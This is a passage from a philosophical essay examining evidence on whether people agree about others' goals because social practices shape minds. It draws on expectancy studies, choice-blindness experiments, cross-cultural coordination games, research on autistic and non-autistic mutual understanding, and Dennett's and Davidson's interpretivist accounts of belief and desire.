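These findings limit how much individual expectations can do, but they do not show that mindshaping is weak. Studies of this kind compare pupils of whom a teacher expects different things, so they cannot detect the effect of an expectation she has of all her pupils. Every teacher in the sample presumably expected her pupils to sit at desks, take turns and want good marks, and if those expectations shaped the children, they shaped all of them. Zawidzki is mostly interested in shaping that makes people alike. Weak expectancy effects are therefore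 compatible with his view, but the research gives it little support because it did not measure that kind of shaping.

### When the interpreter is sure and the target is not

Peters thinks that attributions change people most when the person making them is convinced they are true. He imagines a mother who would like her son to be a gifted pianist and wishfully believes that he is. If the boy can tell that she only wants it to be true, he will expect her to be less disappointed if he turns out not to be gifted, and her attribution will put less pressure on him. Peters compares this with the littering experiment, in which children who were told that they ought to be tidy soon went back to littering. An attribution that the boy hears as a wish similarly amounts to telling him that he ought to be a good pianist.

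He cites two pieces of psychological evidence. In classrooms, self-fulfilling effects come mainly from teachers who feel certain that a particular pupil is more capable than the rest. Swann and Ely (1984) studied cases where one person's expectation of another conflicted with the other's self-view. The expectation tended to be self-fulfilling only when the person holding it was certain and the target was uncertain. Otherwise, the target's self-view tended to hold up.

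Peters concludes that strong shaping depends on mindreading. The attributer must believe she has detected something already there, and the target must detect her conviction. But the littering experiment suggests that this conviction can be feigned. The researchers described the children as they did to change them, and nothing in the design required anyone to believe the description. It worked because the children took it as a sincere judgement about what they were like. So an attribution works by appearing to be a successful reading, and a convincing pretence can be as effective as an actual reading.

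Peters can accept much of this. He points out that people often can't spare the effort of hiding a lack of conviction, so the easiest way to seem convinced in ordinary life is to be convinced. The children still had to interpret the speaker as sincere, which is a kind of mindreading. This supports his view that mindreading and mindshaping are entangled, but it doesn't show that the attributer's interpretation has to be right. In these cases it usually starts out wrong, or at least unfounded.

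The combination that Swann and Ely identified also helps explain why average effects are small. For an attribution to change someone a great deal, the attributer must be confident and mistaken, and the target must be unsure. Each of these conditions is fairly common, but they occur together less often, because people tend to be certain of a judgement when they have good evidence for it, and then it is usually already true. A mother whose son practises the piano for two hours a day without being asked is sure that he likes it, but her attribution doesn't make him like it, because he already does.

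They probably occur together most often in childhood and when somebody enters an unfamiliar practice. A new apprentice may have no settled view about whether he wants to be a craftsman or just to earn a wage, while the people around him assume he wants to be a craftsman. Zawidzki emphasises early and lifelong shaping, and these would be the cases in which to look for it. An attribution can change almost nothing about what the customer in the restaurant wants, because he already knows whether he wants a waiter.

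### Defending choices one did not make

The most direct evidence about preferences comes from studies Peters mentions, in which people falsely ascribed decisions and desires to themselves without realizing it and then acted in line with them. He suggests that trying to live up to a mistaken self-description may lead someone to acquire the desire.

Psychologists have produced such mistakes in research on choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they generally explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

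In a 2014 experiment, the same group checked whether this affected people's later preferences. Participants saw the pairs again, chose a second time, and rated the faces. They chose the faces they had originally rejected more often than they otherwise would have, and rated them as more attractive.

Strandberg and colleagues (2018) did something similar with political opinions. They secretly changed some of people's survey answers to the opposite position. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When they did not, their opinions shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger when the researchers had asked participants to give arguments for the answers.

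Two accounts of self-knowledge explain this differently. Peter Carruthers, whose view de Bruin describes, holds that people interpret themselves with the same mindreading ability they use on others, only with more information. On this view, a participant sees that she is holding a photograph she has apparently chosen, infers that she likes the face, and misreads herself because the evidence is false. On McGeer's view, she has taken on a commitment and tries to live up to it. The effect of giving arguments fits McGeer's account slightly better, since someone who has defended a position to another person has more to live up to. But people may also be persuaded by their own arguments, as they are by other people's, which would explain the effect without a sense of commitment.

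Choice blindness experiments attribute a preference to someone under ideal conditions for her to accept it. The evidence looks conclusive because she seems to have made the choice herself, and no one appears to be trying to influence her. She also usually has no strong view on the matter. People who cared a great deal about a political question would presumably be more likely to notice that the answer in front of them was not theirs. A week is longer than most experiments on self-ascription last, but changing a preference between two strangers' faces has no real consequences. It would be much harder to persuade someone that he had chosen a career and have him still want it a year later.

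### Descriptions that come from psychology

Many of the descriptions that people now apply to themselves and each other come from psychologists. Curry's *How scientific psychology shapes minds* uses the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of an interactive kind, a classification that influences the behaviour of the people it describes. These people may react to the label or to how others treat them because of it. If they change enough, psychologists may need a new classification, and people may then change again. Hacking calls such cycles looping effects.

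Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is one of Hacking's examples. Teachers used to call some children fidgety. In the twentieth century clinicians began to classify them as hyperactive, and schools placed them in rooms with as little stimulation as possible. Curry imagines a child who would have become the class clown in a full classroom, where he could find material by watching the schoolyard through a window. In a bare room with hardly any audience, he tells different jokes. Clinicians later decided that the underlying problem was poor attention, and changed the treatment again. Hacking suggests that children diagnosed with ADHD may differ from the children once called fidgety, because each label brought its own treatment.

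The case of IQ is closer to a change in goals. Armies, universities and employers adopted IQ tests, and the public increasingly thought of intelligence as what the tests measure. Over the same century, each generation in post-industrial countries scored higher than the last. Curry thinks people cultivated the abilities tested partly because they had come to value high scores. Longer schooling and better nutrition could also explain the rise, so the example illustrates a looping effect but is weak evidence for one.

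Curry also thinks the idea has limits. If people have implicit biases (automatic attitudes towards social groups that they do not consciously endorse), they presumably had them before psychologists invented the term, and the concept merely leads them to count those attitudes as part of who they are. He cites a review by Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe, who found that people mostly fit findings from neuroscience into beliefs they already hold. For instance, people point to the brain's capacity to change as support for their belief in free will, rather than concluding that the brain determines what they do.

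Such loops involve whole institutions and last for decades, so classroom experiments cannot measure them. For the same reason, researchers rarely have a comparable population without the label, which makes it very hard to separate the label's effect from other changes over the same period.

### How much agreement about goals could this explain?

Most of this research measured traits or performance, so applying it to goals involves some guesswork. But the size of the effects suggests roughly how much attributions could do by themselves. Suppose the people in a village are undecided between visiting the library and catching a train, and half would choose each without outside influence. Now suppose all the neighbours expect everyone to want the library, and this moves people as much as teachers' expectations move pupils.

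| Size of effect | Share who come to want the library | Chance that two villagers want the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 0.07 (average weighted by sample size) | 53.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.17 (simple average) | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| 0.40 (largest in Jussim's collection) | 70% | 58% |

A neighbour who always guesses the library would be right somewhat more often than before, but the villagers would hardly be more alike, except with the largest effect. Signalling increased agreement more in the earlier village example, though the two results aren't strictly comparable. It is a much easier way to become understood because it doesn't need to change what anyone wants.

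The calculation also assumes that the neighbours expect the same thing. If half of them expected the library and half the station, their influences would roughly cancel out. Attributions can therefore spread and stabilise agreement among interpreters, and can make what the interpreters agree on true of people it was false of before. But something else has to produce the agreement first. In the schools, too, the expectation had to come from an experimenter or from a shared idea of what a promising pupil looks like.

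Shared practice may give attributions a common direction. People attribute to one another the goals that their community recognises, so their attributions push in the same direction far more often than they would by chance. Hardly anyone tells a child that she is the kind of person who wants to stroll about with no destination. A child who hears from nearly everyone, for fifteen years, that she is the kind of person who wants to do well at school is under a much steadier influence than a pupil whose teacher thinks slightly better of her than of her neighbour. The classroom evidence suggests that the effect of one teacher's opinion fades once the pupil moves on, but if every teacher holds the same expectation, she will meet it again with the next one.

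Research on expectations has mostly not examined whether a pupil has internalised the goal. Researchers cannot tell from her marks whether she wants good marks, wants to please her teachers, or has never considered wanting anything else. To find out, they would again need to see her private choices, preferably some time after she has left school.

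## Does agreement hold between people who do not share a practice?

The child who hears for fifteen years that she wants to do well at school would probably hear other things about herself if she grew up somewhere else. If people agree about goals because they share a practice, people who don't share one should agree less. Visitors and hosts should misread each other, even though each group understands its own members well.

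The two directions matter because trouble between groups can have other causes. Suppose members of groups A and B interpret one another, and an experimenter can check their answers. The percentages of correct answers in this table are invented:

| Source of the trouble | A interprets A | A interprets B | B interprets A | B interprets B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's members are poor interpreters | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
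| B's members are hard to interpret | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| The two groups do not match | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

The mindshaping thesis predicts that people from A and B will each interpret members of their own group better than members of the other. Testing only interpreters from A cannot confirm this, because they would score the same if B's members were hard for everyone to interpret. Even the full pattern would not prove that shared norms matter, since simulation theorists expect it too, as they would expect Apperly's finding about similarity. A failed prediction would therefore count against the thesis more than a successful one would support it.

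### Meeting a stranger in New York

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined two strangers who have to meet in New York but have not agreed on a time or place and cannot communicate. The standard answer is noon at Grand Central Station. The station is no better than Central Park, except that each stranger expects the other to choose it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. Focal points vary from place to place. For two people trying to meet in Vienna, *Communication and action predictability* suggests Karl's Church.

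This is the simplest kind of Lewis's coordination problems, and economists call it a pure coordination game. The players gain equally from any match, so the payoffs do not help them choose. Replicating the partner's reasoning does not help either, because each player's choice depends on the other's. Players have to find an answer that strikes both as the obvious one.

People trying to match a partner may not give the first answer that comes to mind. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked university students to name any positive number. Of those trying to match a partner, 40 per cent said 1. Among those who only had to think of a number, 7 was the most common answer and 1 came fourth. But the researchers found a shift like this in only 4 of their 20 problems. Students at one university probably have similar ideas about what is obvious even when they are not trying to match anybody, so they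 are poor subjects for testing whether agreement extends beyond a shared practice.

Pérez-Zapata and Apperly's *Mindshaping, Coordination, and Intuitive Alignment* describes nine studies with 1,148 participants from more varied groups, including children and adults, younger and older Britons, and people from many countries. Nearly everyone could coordinate within their own group. Even five-year-olds did so on three tasks out of four, though less well than adults. But different groups often settled on different answers. Asked to complete "In a garden, you would find a", 40 per cent of six- and seven-year-olds chose "bird", compared with 4 per cent of adults. In one picture task, 73 per cent of adults chose an option that few of the older children and none of the youngest chose.

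These differences are large enough to cause trouble between groups. In the clearest example, a study of 100 Chileans and 100 South Africans, participants had to name a city that their partner would also name. The partner was sometimes from their own country and sometimes from anywhere in the world.

| Partner | Chileans' answers | South Africans' answers |
|---|---|---|
| From the same country | Santiago 94%, Concepción 1% | Cape Town 42%, Johannesburg 37% |
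| From anywhere in the world | New York 52%, Paris 6%, Santiago 4% | New York 64%, Paris 8%, Johannesburg 6%, Cape Town 1% |

We can calculate from these percentages how often two randomly chosen people would match. When thinking of each other, two Chileans would both say Santiago about 88 per cent of the time, and two South Africans would match on Cape Town or Johannesburg about 31 per cent of the time. A Chilean and a South African would hardly ever match if both gave the answers they give for a compatriot. But when both allow for a partner from anywhere, they match on New York or Paris about 34 per cent of the time. On this question, a South African would do about as well with a Chilean as with another South African.

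### How people adjust to outsiders

Perez-Zapata, Isoni and colleagues (2026) report the Chilean study and two others in full in *Three International Studies on Pure Coordination Games*. Zawidzki, the thesis's main defender, is a co-author. Each answer's score was roughly the share of the person's own group who gave the same answer for the same kind of partner. People usually agreed less about what to say to outsiders. Among Britons the average score fell from 0.39 for a British partner to 0.26 for a South African one. Among South Africans it fell from 0.33 to 0.17 when the partner was British. The drop was much smaller for Chileans (0.04) and South Africans (0.06) whose partner could be from anywhere. All of these averages were well above chance, which was between about 0.05 and 0.11.

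Whether agreement fell with foreign partners depended on the question. In the first of the three studies, Britons tried to match the answers of either other Britons or people from 29 other countries. When they were asked to name a typical dish, their score fell from 0.50 with British partners to 0.15 with foreign ones. When they were asked to name a mountain, it rose from 0.57 to 0.82, and all 31 Britons asked to name a sport for a foreign partner gave the same answer. Food is part of a local way of life, whereas the highest mountains and the most popular sports are known nearly everywhere.

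In the study of Chileans and South Africans, the researchers also scored each group's answers against what the other group said at home. The scores were close to chance, so the two groups shared hardly any home answers, and neither used the other's home answers to coordinate with outsiders. The groups coordinated successfully through what the researchers call "unique new intuitions", answers that became obvious only because the partner was from elsewhere.

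South Africans seem to have understood Britons better than Britons understood them. When South Africans tried to match a British partner, their answers agreed more with the answers Britons give each other (0.22) than with other South Africans' attempts (0.17). When Britons tried to match South Africans, their answers agreed with the answers South Africans give each other only slightly more than expected by chance. South Africans may see more of British life than Britons see of theirs, or the answers Britons give at home may be better known around the world.

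This counts against a rigid version of the thesis, in which training gives people one set of expectations that they apply everywhere. Pérez-Zapata and Apperly propose that people build intuitions by interacting with others and can use different intuitions with different partners. They predict that people who have dealt with a wider range of others will adapt better. The evidence for this prediction is weak so far. In the British and South African study, people who scored higher on a scale of cultural competence also coordinated somewhat better, but the researchers did not replicate this with Chileans and South Africans.

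A defender of the thesis could say that adapting to outsiders also relies on a shared practice, only a wider and thinner one. Chileans and South Africans both know New York from films, news and school. This may well be true, but if any successful agreement counts as evidence of a shared practice, the thesis no longer predicts anything. Testing it requires establishing what people share before seeing whether they agree. *A notion of prominence for games* (2021) offers one possible measure, how often a label occurs in a large body of text such as Google Books, on the assumption that more frequent labels stand out more. If this measure predicts people's answers, they may need only similar exposure to the world to agree. That is much less than a practice in McGeer and Zawidzki's sense, since nobody corrects a Chilean who names Lima.

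These games measure shared intuitions, not the attribution of goals. Every player already knows that the partner wants to give the same answer, so nobody has to judge from a person's behaviour what he is after. Pérez-Zapata and Apperly connect the games with goals by arguing that people with similar intuitions will find the same explanation of someone's behaviour obvious. Their only evidence linking the two abilities is indirect. Perez Zapata (2023), in *The cognitive basis of alignment of intuitions*, reports that skill at the social versions of these games may help to account for people's performance on tests of mindreading, even after allowing for their background and verbal ability. That finding does not show which ability supports the other, or whether both depend on something else.

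The games also make adapting easier because the experimenter tells people when their partner may be foreign, whereas in ordinary life they have to notice this themselves. McGeer gives the example of eye contact in Japan, where it is rude or aggressive to hold someone's gaze for long, especially someone of higher status, and quick glances convey respect. A visitor from Europe may conclude that a person who glances away is dishonest or pathologically shy. He could instead suppose that the person is following a different norm, but McGeer thinks this takes more empathy and background knowledge than most people have. A visitor who misreads the glances would be confidently wrong about what the person is trying to do, and other European visitors would probably agree with him.

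### Do autistic and non-autistic people misread each other?

McGeer's most striking example is autism. Psychologists have long studied the trouble autistic people have understanding others, but McGeer argues that non-autistic people have just as much trouble understanding autistic people, and calls the problem "tellingly symmetrical". She quotes a 28-year-old autistic man who found it incredible that people with far better communication skills than his told him he lacked empathy, yet had never noticed how wide the gap was between him and them.

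McGeer thinks that the standard view cannot easily explain why autistic and non-autistic people fail to understand each other. Its proponents usually assume that autistic people have difficulty representing mental states, but that their own beliefs and desires work in the ordinary way. If so, non-autistic people, whose ability to detect mental states is intact, should be able to understand them. McGeer thinks the failure is mutual because autistic people do not come to regulate themselves by the usual norms. A simulation theorist could explain it just as well by giving up the assumption that autistic minds otherwise work in the ordinary way.

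One direction of the claim has fairly good support. Pillai, Sheppard and Mitchell (2012), in *Can People Guess What Happened to Others from Their Reactions?*, devised a test in which people watch videos of others reacting to a researcher and work out which of four ways the researcher had behaved. Their 35 viewers managed this from a small sample of behaviour. Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016), in *How easy is it to read the minds of people with autism*, showed non-autistic viewers the reactions of both autistic and non-autistic people, and the viewers did better with the non-autistic people.

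The autistic people's faces and movements did convey something, but not what the viewers expected. A further set of viewers rated the two groups as equally expressive in response to three of the four events, and in a third study viewers described the groups' reactions in different words. All the viewers were non-autistic, so the experiments cannot show whether autistic viewers would have done better.

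People who are hard to read also seem to be viewed less favourably. In *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, by Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), non-autistic people rated the non-autistic people in the videos more favourably than the autistic ones. People who were easier to read got better ratings, whether or not they were autistic, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.63 in two studies. Viewers may dislike people they find hard to interpret, although Alkhaldi and colleagues point out that the correlation has other possible explanations. If viewers do dislike them for this reason, people have a reason to make themselves readable even when nobody deliberately enforces a norm.

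Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Takes Two*, tested how well autistic and non-autistic adults interpret each other's movements. Adults from both groups moved two triangles by hand to make short animations that portrayed mental states, and then people from both groups tried to identify the states. In their study, non-autistic people did better with animations by non-autistic people, while autistic people did equally well with both sets.

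This result does not fit the symmetrical pattern, in which autistic people (group B in the table above) would interpret other autistic people better than they interpret non-autistic people (group A). A mismatch could still contribute to the result. If a mismatch lowered scores by 10 points and autistic people's animations were 10 points harder for everyone, non-autistic viewers would score 20 points lower on autistic people's animations than on non-autistic people's, while autistic viewers would score the same on both. But the same result would appear if autistic viewers picked up too little from either set for a difference to show.

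People's opinions of their own abilities are closer to what McGeer describes. In *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, non-autistic people thought they were particularly good at reading other non-autistic people, and autistic people thought they were particularly bad at reading non-autistic people. Autistic people reported no such difficulty with one another. These are beliefs about mindreading, not measurements of it, and people can be confident about minds they regularly misread.

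### Passing a story along

*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) reported the experiment that seemed to show the mismatch most clearly. A researcher told a story to one person, who retold it to the next, and so on along a chain of eight. Some chains were all autistic, some were all non-autistic, and in the rest autistic and non-autistic people alternated. Autistic chains preserved as much of the story as non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost it faster. The results fitted the theory of "double empathy", which holds that communication between the groups suffers from a mismatch, not a deficit on one side. But the 72 participants made up only nine chains, three of each kind, and the people in a chain depended on those before them.

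Crompton's group has since repeated the experiment on a larger scale and did not find the difference again. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton, Foster and colleagues tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of about six. The study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had the results. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual one.

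Mixed chains did as well as the others on both stories. The researchers compared statistical models that included the type of chain with simpler ones that ignored it, and the results favoured the simpler model by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual one. Autistic chains did lose details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic chains, but this difference was not predicted and only just reached statistical significance.

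Participants also rated how well they had got on. People in non-autistic chains gave higher ratings than people in mixed chains, but people in autistic chains gave about the same ratings as those in mixed chains. A clear preference for one's own group therefore appeared only among non-autistic participants.

Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, obtained a similar result with a puzzle toy made of 24 wedges. Each participant showed the next how to twist it into the shape of a dog, and mixed chains again did no worse. This adds only limited evidence, because the researchers worked at the same three universities as in the earlier study, over nearly the same period, and apparently with nearly the same people.

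Crompton and colleagues suggest that the larger sample was more varied, and that differences in age, gender and ethnicity may have masked the effect of mismatched diagnoses. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If it is right, it complicates the idea of a border between practices. Everyone in the study was from a Western country and spoke fluent English, and an autistic student in Dallas may have more in common with a non-autistic classmate than with an autistic pensioner in Edinburgh.

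Crompton and colleagues also raise the possibility that some autistic participants were masking, which means working hard to fit in by hiding autistic behaviour. Masking could help a mixed chain, though they suspect that its short-term success may come at the expense of long-term mental health. They did not measure masking, but if it helped, the mixed chains succeeded partly because some people made themselves easier for others to understand. Someone who forces herself to make eye contact while wishing she did not have to is conforming, and she makes the effort even though the difficulty involves both people.

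Passing on a story tests memory and communication, so neither the 2020 result nor the failure to replicate it is direct evidence about whether people recognise one another's goals. The studies that come closer to goals support the claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people, but not McGeer's claim that they do so "just as much" as autistic people misread them.

It is also unclear what her view should predict. If autistic people understand one another well, shared training is unlikely to be the reason, since most of them grew up among non-autistic people who corrected them by non-autistic norms. Similarity is a better explanation. Crompton and colleagues cite experiments in which autistic and non-autistic people each predicted the actions of their own group more accurately. These experiments show the symmetrical pattern, but only in how people move, which norms about belief and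 desire do little to shape. So the best evidence for the symmetry favours simulation at least as much as it favours the regulative view.

### Triangles that do nothing to be understood

People also agree about the goals of targets that have not learned any norms, which is a problem for the thesis. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film largely agreed about what the triangles and the circle were trying to do, and McGeer notes that researchers have repeated the finding with many other simple stimuli. The shapes have no goals and make no effort to be understood, so this agreement cannot depend on mindshaping of the targets.

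It could still depend on the viewers. In a study McGeer mentions, Ami Klin (2000) showed the film to autistic people who could pass the standard tests of false belief, including harder versions. They spontaneously said very little about mental states. So being able to work out what someone believes is not enough to make a person see the film as most people do. Klin's comparison cannot settle whether the usual viewers see it that way because of training or an inborn disposition.

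Whoever animates a triangle may give it movements that people around them would recognise as chasing or hiding. Edey and colleagues found that non-autistic viewers had more trouble interpreting triangles that autistic people had moved, which suggests that the animator's background matters. Viewers may therefore agree about the film partly because their background is similar to its makers'. Researchers could separate the effects of the viewers' and film-makers' backgrounds by showing people from several societies the same films, some of them made in each society. If viewers everywhere agree about all the films, neither they nor the film-makers need a shared practice. The triangles' movements reflect their makers' conventions if viewers agree mainly about films from their own society.

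### Reading a squirrel

Animals, unlike triangles, have goals, so people can be right about them, and often are. McGeer gives the example of a squirrel that runs from a barking dog. The squirrel has learned no norms, but anyone who sees it run knows why. She explains this by arguing that a flexible creature has to behave more or less rationally to survive.

Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she explains how an interpreter can use this. The interpreter first asks which beliefs the creature ought to form given what it can perceive, then which desires it ought to have given its needs, and finally what it ought to do given those beliefs and desires. The squirrel has heard the dog, it needs to avoid being eaten, and the tree is close. The squirrel does not have to know any of the norms the interpreter uses.

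This answer is sound as far as it goes, but accepting it means granting that people can read the goals of a creature that no practice has shaped, as long as they know roughly what it perceives and needs. They use the same principle of rationality as inverse planning, so at this level McGeer and the standard view explain successful interpretation in much the same way. She even allows that the core norms are to some extent "written into our nature as rational beings". If so, two interpreters could agree about a squirrel's goals without having had the same training, or any training.

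The concession also applies to people. A stranger from a very different society who runs from a dog, reaches for water or shelters from the rain is as easy to understand as the squirrel, and for the same reason.

McGeer may be right that shared norms let people understand one another far better than they understand squirrels. But she admits that language accounts for some of the difference, since Dr Jones, who darts into her office to avoid a scheming colleague, can say what is on her mind. Similarity must account for some of it too, because other people have bodies, senses and fears like Dr Jones's, and most of them have avoided a colleague. Comparing humans with squirrels varies norms, language and similarity all at once, so it cannot show how much shared norms contribute. Comparing people whose norms differ but who are otherwise alike would be more informative, but studies of mutual misreading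 have not yet done this cleanly.

Survival ensures only that the squirrel acts *as if* it wanted to escape. A squirrel that wanted to be caught but always chose the worst means of getting caught would live just as long, like the chess player who tries to lose and keeps winning. McGeer claims only that people can represent such creatures as rational. She takes no position on whether this is enough to show that they really have those beliefs and desires.

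Survival also doesn't help with conventional actions, such as the restaurant customer's raised hand. A visitor from a place without waiters would have to learn what the gesture meant by seeing what usually happens next.

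## If agreement is coordination, is there still a fact about what a person wants?

Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film agree about what the triangles want, although triangles want nothing. People also agree that a squirrel running from a dog wants to escape, and it probably does. So agreement among onlookers cannot by itself make an attribution true. It isn't always good evidence of truth either. Neighbours may agree about what a man wants only because they interpret people in the same way, and he may play along to avoid their questions. Philosophers disagree about what else a correct attribution requires.

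### States that were already there

On the standard view, a desire is a state of a person that helps to cause what he does, whether or not anyone notices it. Ron either wants to be a cabinetmaker or he does not, and if several people think he does, their agreement is evidence that he does. The best argument for this view is that it explains how people can be wrong about what someone wants. A whole village can be wrong about a man who would rather stroll than go to the library, and if he admits this to his daughter at the end of his life, she learns something that was true all along.

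Agreement may prove little about what a person wants. In the village example, a neighbour who sees a man take the library lane when he is not signalling puts the probability that he is going to the library at 0.92. If another neighbour sees him take it on a different day, and his goal is the same, the two observations together raise the probability to 0.993. If both neighbours watched the same walk, the probability stays at 0.92 however firmly they agree, because neither has evidence that the other lacks. And if they share a mistaken idea of where the lane leads, they will reach the same wrong conclusion.

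One could ask the man, and psychologists often judge interpreters' accuracy by comparing their answers with what targets say about themselves. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, object that philosophers have long disputed whether people have accurate access to their own thoughts. If Carruthers is right, people only interpret themselves. Studies that use such comparisons have also found only limited evidence that some interpreters are consistently more accurate than others. But a defender of the standard view can accept all this, because there may be a fact about what the man wants even if it is hard to check.

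### Patterns and measurements

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs and desires to patterns in noisy data. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every point, even if that description gets some points wrong. From the short claim that the customer in the restaurant wants a waiter, we can predict that he will look up when one passes, lower his hand when one comes, and order something. On this view, an attribution is correct if it predicts well, so the facts about a person's mind depend on which interpretations succeed, not the other way round.

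This view is attractive because it allows attributions to be true, of squirrels as well as people, without anyone finding a matching state in the brain. Dennett accepts that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person, each with its own errors, and that there may be no deeper fact that decides between them. Brons (2019) develops the analogy in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, arguing that a belief report describes what someone believes without specifying its exact content.

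The villager who would rather stroll is a problem for this view, because "he wants to go to the library" correctly predicts every walk he takes. Dennett could reply that a good attribution must also predict what the villager would do if his neighbours went on holiday. This seems right, but if they never go, the correct attribution depends on something about him that his actual behaviour never reveals. The remaining disagreement with the standard view is then mostly about whether this something has to be a distinct inner state.

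Donald Davidson held that there are facts about people's minds, as there are about weights and temperatures. He thought we can discover them because a person's attitudes have to form a largely rational pattern. For instance, the person's beliefs must be mostly consistent, and they must agree with their interpreter about what is evidence for what. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, attributes to both Dennett and Davidson the conjecture that there is no gap between the best judgements about someone's beliefs and desires and the truth about them. By "best" he means the judgements of an idealised interpreter under ideal conditions, so agreement among a person's neighbours is not enough.

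Davidson also thought that interpretation is indeterminate to a limited degree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, this means that there is never a single correct way to determine what a person means and believes. He compared the choice between interpretations to the choice between units. The same coin weighs 10 grams or about 0.35 ounces, and both measurements are correct. Davies (1999), in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, explains that on such an account, a person can have a belief without standing in any causal relation to a proposition, just as a 10-gram coin stands in no causal relation to the number 10.

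Decision theory gives a precise example. Davidson drew on a version by Richard Jeffrey, in which an interpreter works out probabilities and values together from what a person would rather learn to be true. Suppose two interpreters describe a man's attitude to tomorrow's weather like this:

| | Chance he gives to rain | Value of rain to him | Value of dry weather to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interpreter | 50% | −1 | +1 |
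| The other | 40% | −1.25 | +0.83 |

Both interpreters assign a value of zero to learning nothing new. The lower row comes from the upper one by multiplying the probability of each outcome by 1 + 0.2*v*, where *v* is its value, and dividing *v* by the same amount. Doing this to everything he cares about keeps the values in the same order, so the interpreters agree about which of any two pieces of news he would rather hear. His preferences therefore can't show which of them is right. But both interpreters agree that he wants it to stay dry, and disagree only about how much of his attitude to attribute to belief and how much to desire.

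The comparison with units works less well for the disagreements that matter most here. We cannot convert "he wants to go to the library" into "he would rather stroll", because the two lead to different predictions once the neighbours are away. Davidson could accept this and say that the man has a definite preference that an ideal interpreter would find.

Davidson and Dennett can also dismiss the chess player who wants to lose but always picks the move least likely to make him lose. They assume that a person is largely rational, so they need not consider an interpretation that makes every move a blunder. On the standard view such a player is possible, although nobody could identify him from his moves. Researchers have proved a similar limit for machines that learn values from behaviour.

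### Too few observations and imperfect reason

Davidson asked what an interpreter could discover in principle. Apperly and colleagues argue that real interpreters face two obstacles that an ideal interpreter would not.

The more obvious obstacle is that interpreters see very little. Maxi, the counterpart to Sally, is a boy whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. Unless an interpreter observes everything that could follow from his belief, she cannot rule out that he thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. She has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and there is often no logical reason to prefer one set over another. But she benefits from making the same assumptions as the people she wants to agree with, including Maxi.

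The other obstacle is that people are not perfectly rational. Suppose a man chooses the library over a stroll, a stroll over the station, and the station over the library. No consistent ranking fits all three choices, so an interpreter who wants to assign him one must treat one of the choices as a mistake.

| Choice treated as a mistake | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Library over stroll | Stroll, station, library |
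| Stroll over station | Station, library, stroll |
| Station over library | Library, stroll, station |

Each of the three repairs gives him a different favourite. All three leave him equally rational, so rationality cannot settle which repair is best. Apperly and colleagues think the choice depends on practical matters such as the interpreter's culture.

They conclude that successful mindreading requires both identifying mental states accurately and making attributions that other people, including the target, would recognise as plausible and appropriate. They compare it to choosing a present. Bruno has to buy a fiftieth-birthday present from the staff for Tulip, who runs his department. He is confident that she would most enjoy a wine-tasting class, but drawing attention to her liking for alcohol might embarrass her because some of their colleagues do not drink. He buys opera tickets instead,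 and she is delighted.

Their account of how interpreters manage this adapts research on how people think about possibilities, and has three steps:

1. *Partition.* Rules exclude most of the possible mental states at once. Anna Karenina lived in nineteenth-century Russia, so she can have no views about smartphones.
2. *Generate.* A few plausible candidates come to mind. Someone deciding what to cook tends to think of dishes that have generally turned out well. That habit would serve a mindreader badly, because it reflects only her own experience. Apperly and colleagues propose that her candidates come from past dealings with other people, which have made them alike in what they find salient. In conversation, similarly, people pick up one another's words and grammar without having to think about it.
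3. *Select.* The interpreter chooses the candidate that best fits what she knows of the person, the situation and the relevant norms. Roughly, a good choice is one that a group would settle on if its members had enough time to discuss it.

This is coordination because the interpreter has learned from others what they would accept. It is asynchronous because she can do it alone, for instance while lying awake wondering why a friend has not called.

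Apperly and colleagues accept that formal models of inverse planning match human judgements impressively well, but only in toy worlds with few possible beliefs and desires. They cite two modellers, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who doubt that exact inference is feasible with realistic numbers of possibilities. In the restaurant calculation, too, someone had to list the goals before using Bayes' rule to choose between them, so the objection applies mostly to the partition and generate steps. A calculation of this kind may still be the right way to select among candidates, and Apperly and colleagues suggest that formal processes might do this.

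### Does agreement replace accuracy?

Some of what Apperly and colleagues write suggests that accuracy is only part of the standard. Elsewhere they argue that accurate identification is impossible in practice and so cannot be a criterion of success. They also say that their account is about performance, "not metaphysics", and is consistent with any view of what makes an attribution true.

Their arguments support only the weaker claim. An interpreter with too few observations cannot tell which attribution is true, but that does not make the rival attributions equally true. A doctor who sees a patient for five minutes may be unable to choose between two diagnoses, and her colleagues may all favour one of them, but neither fact changes which illness the patient has. Attributions can also be more or less accurate without being exact. Someone who says that Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue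 cupboard is nearer the truth than someone who says he thinks it is in the green one, even if neither has considered Thursdays.

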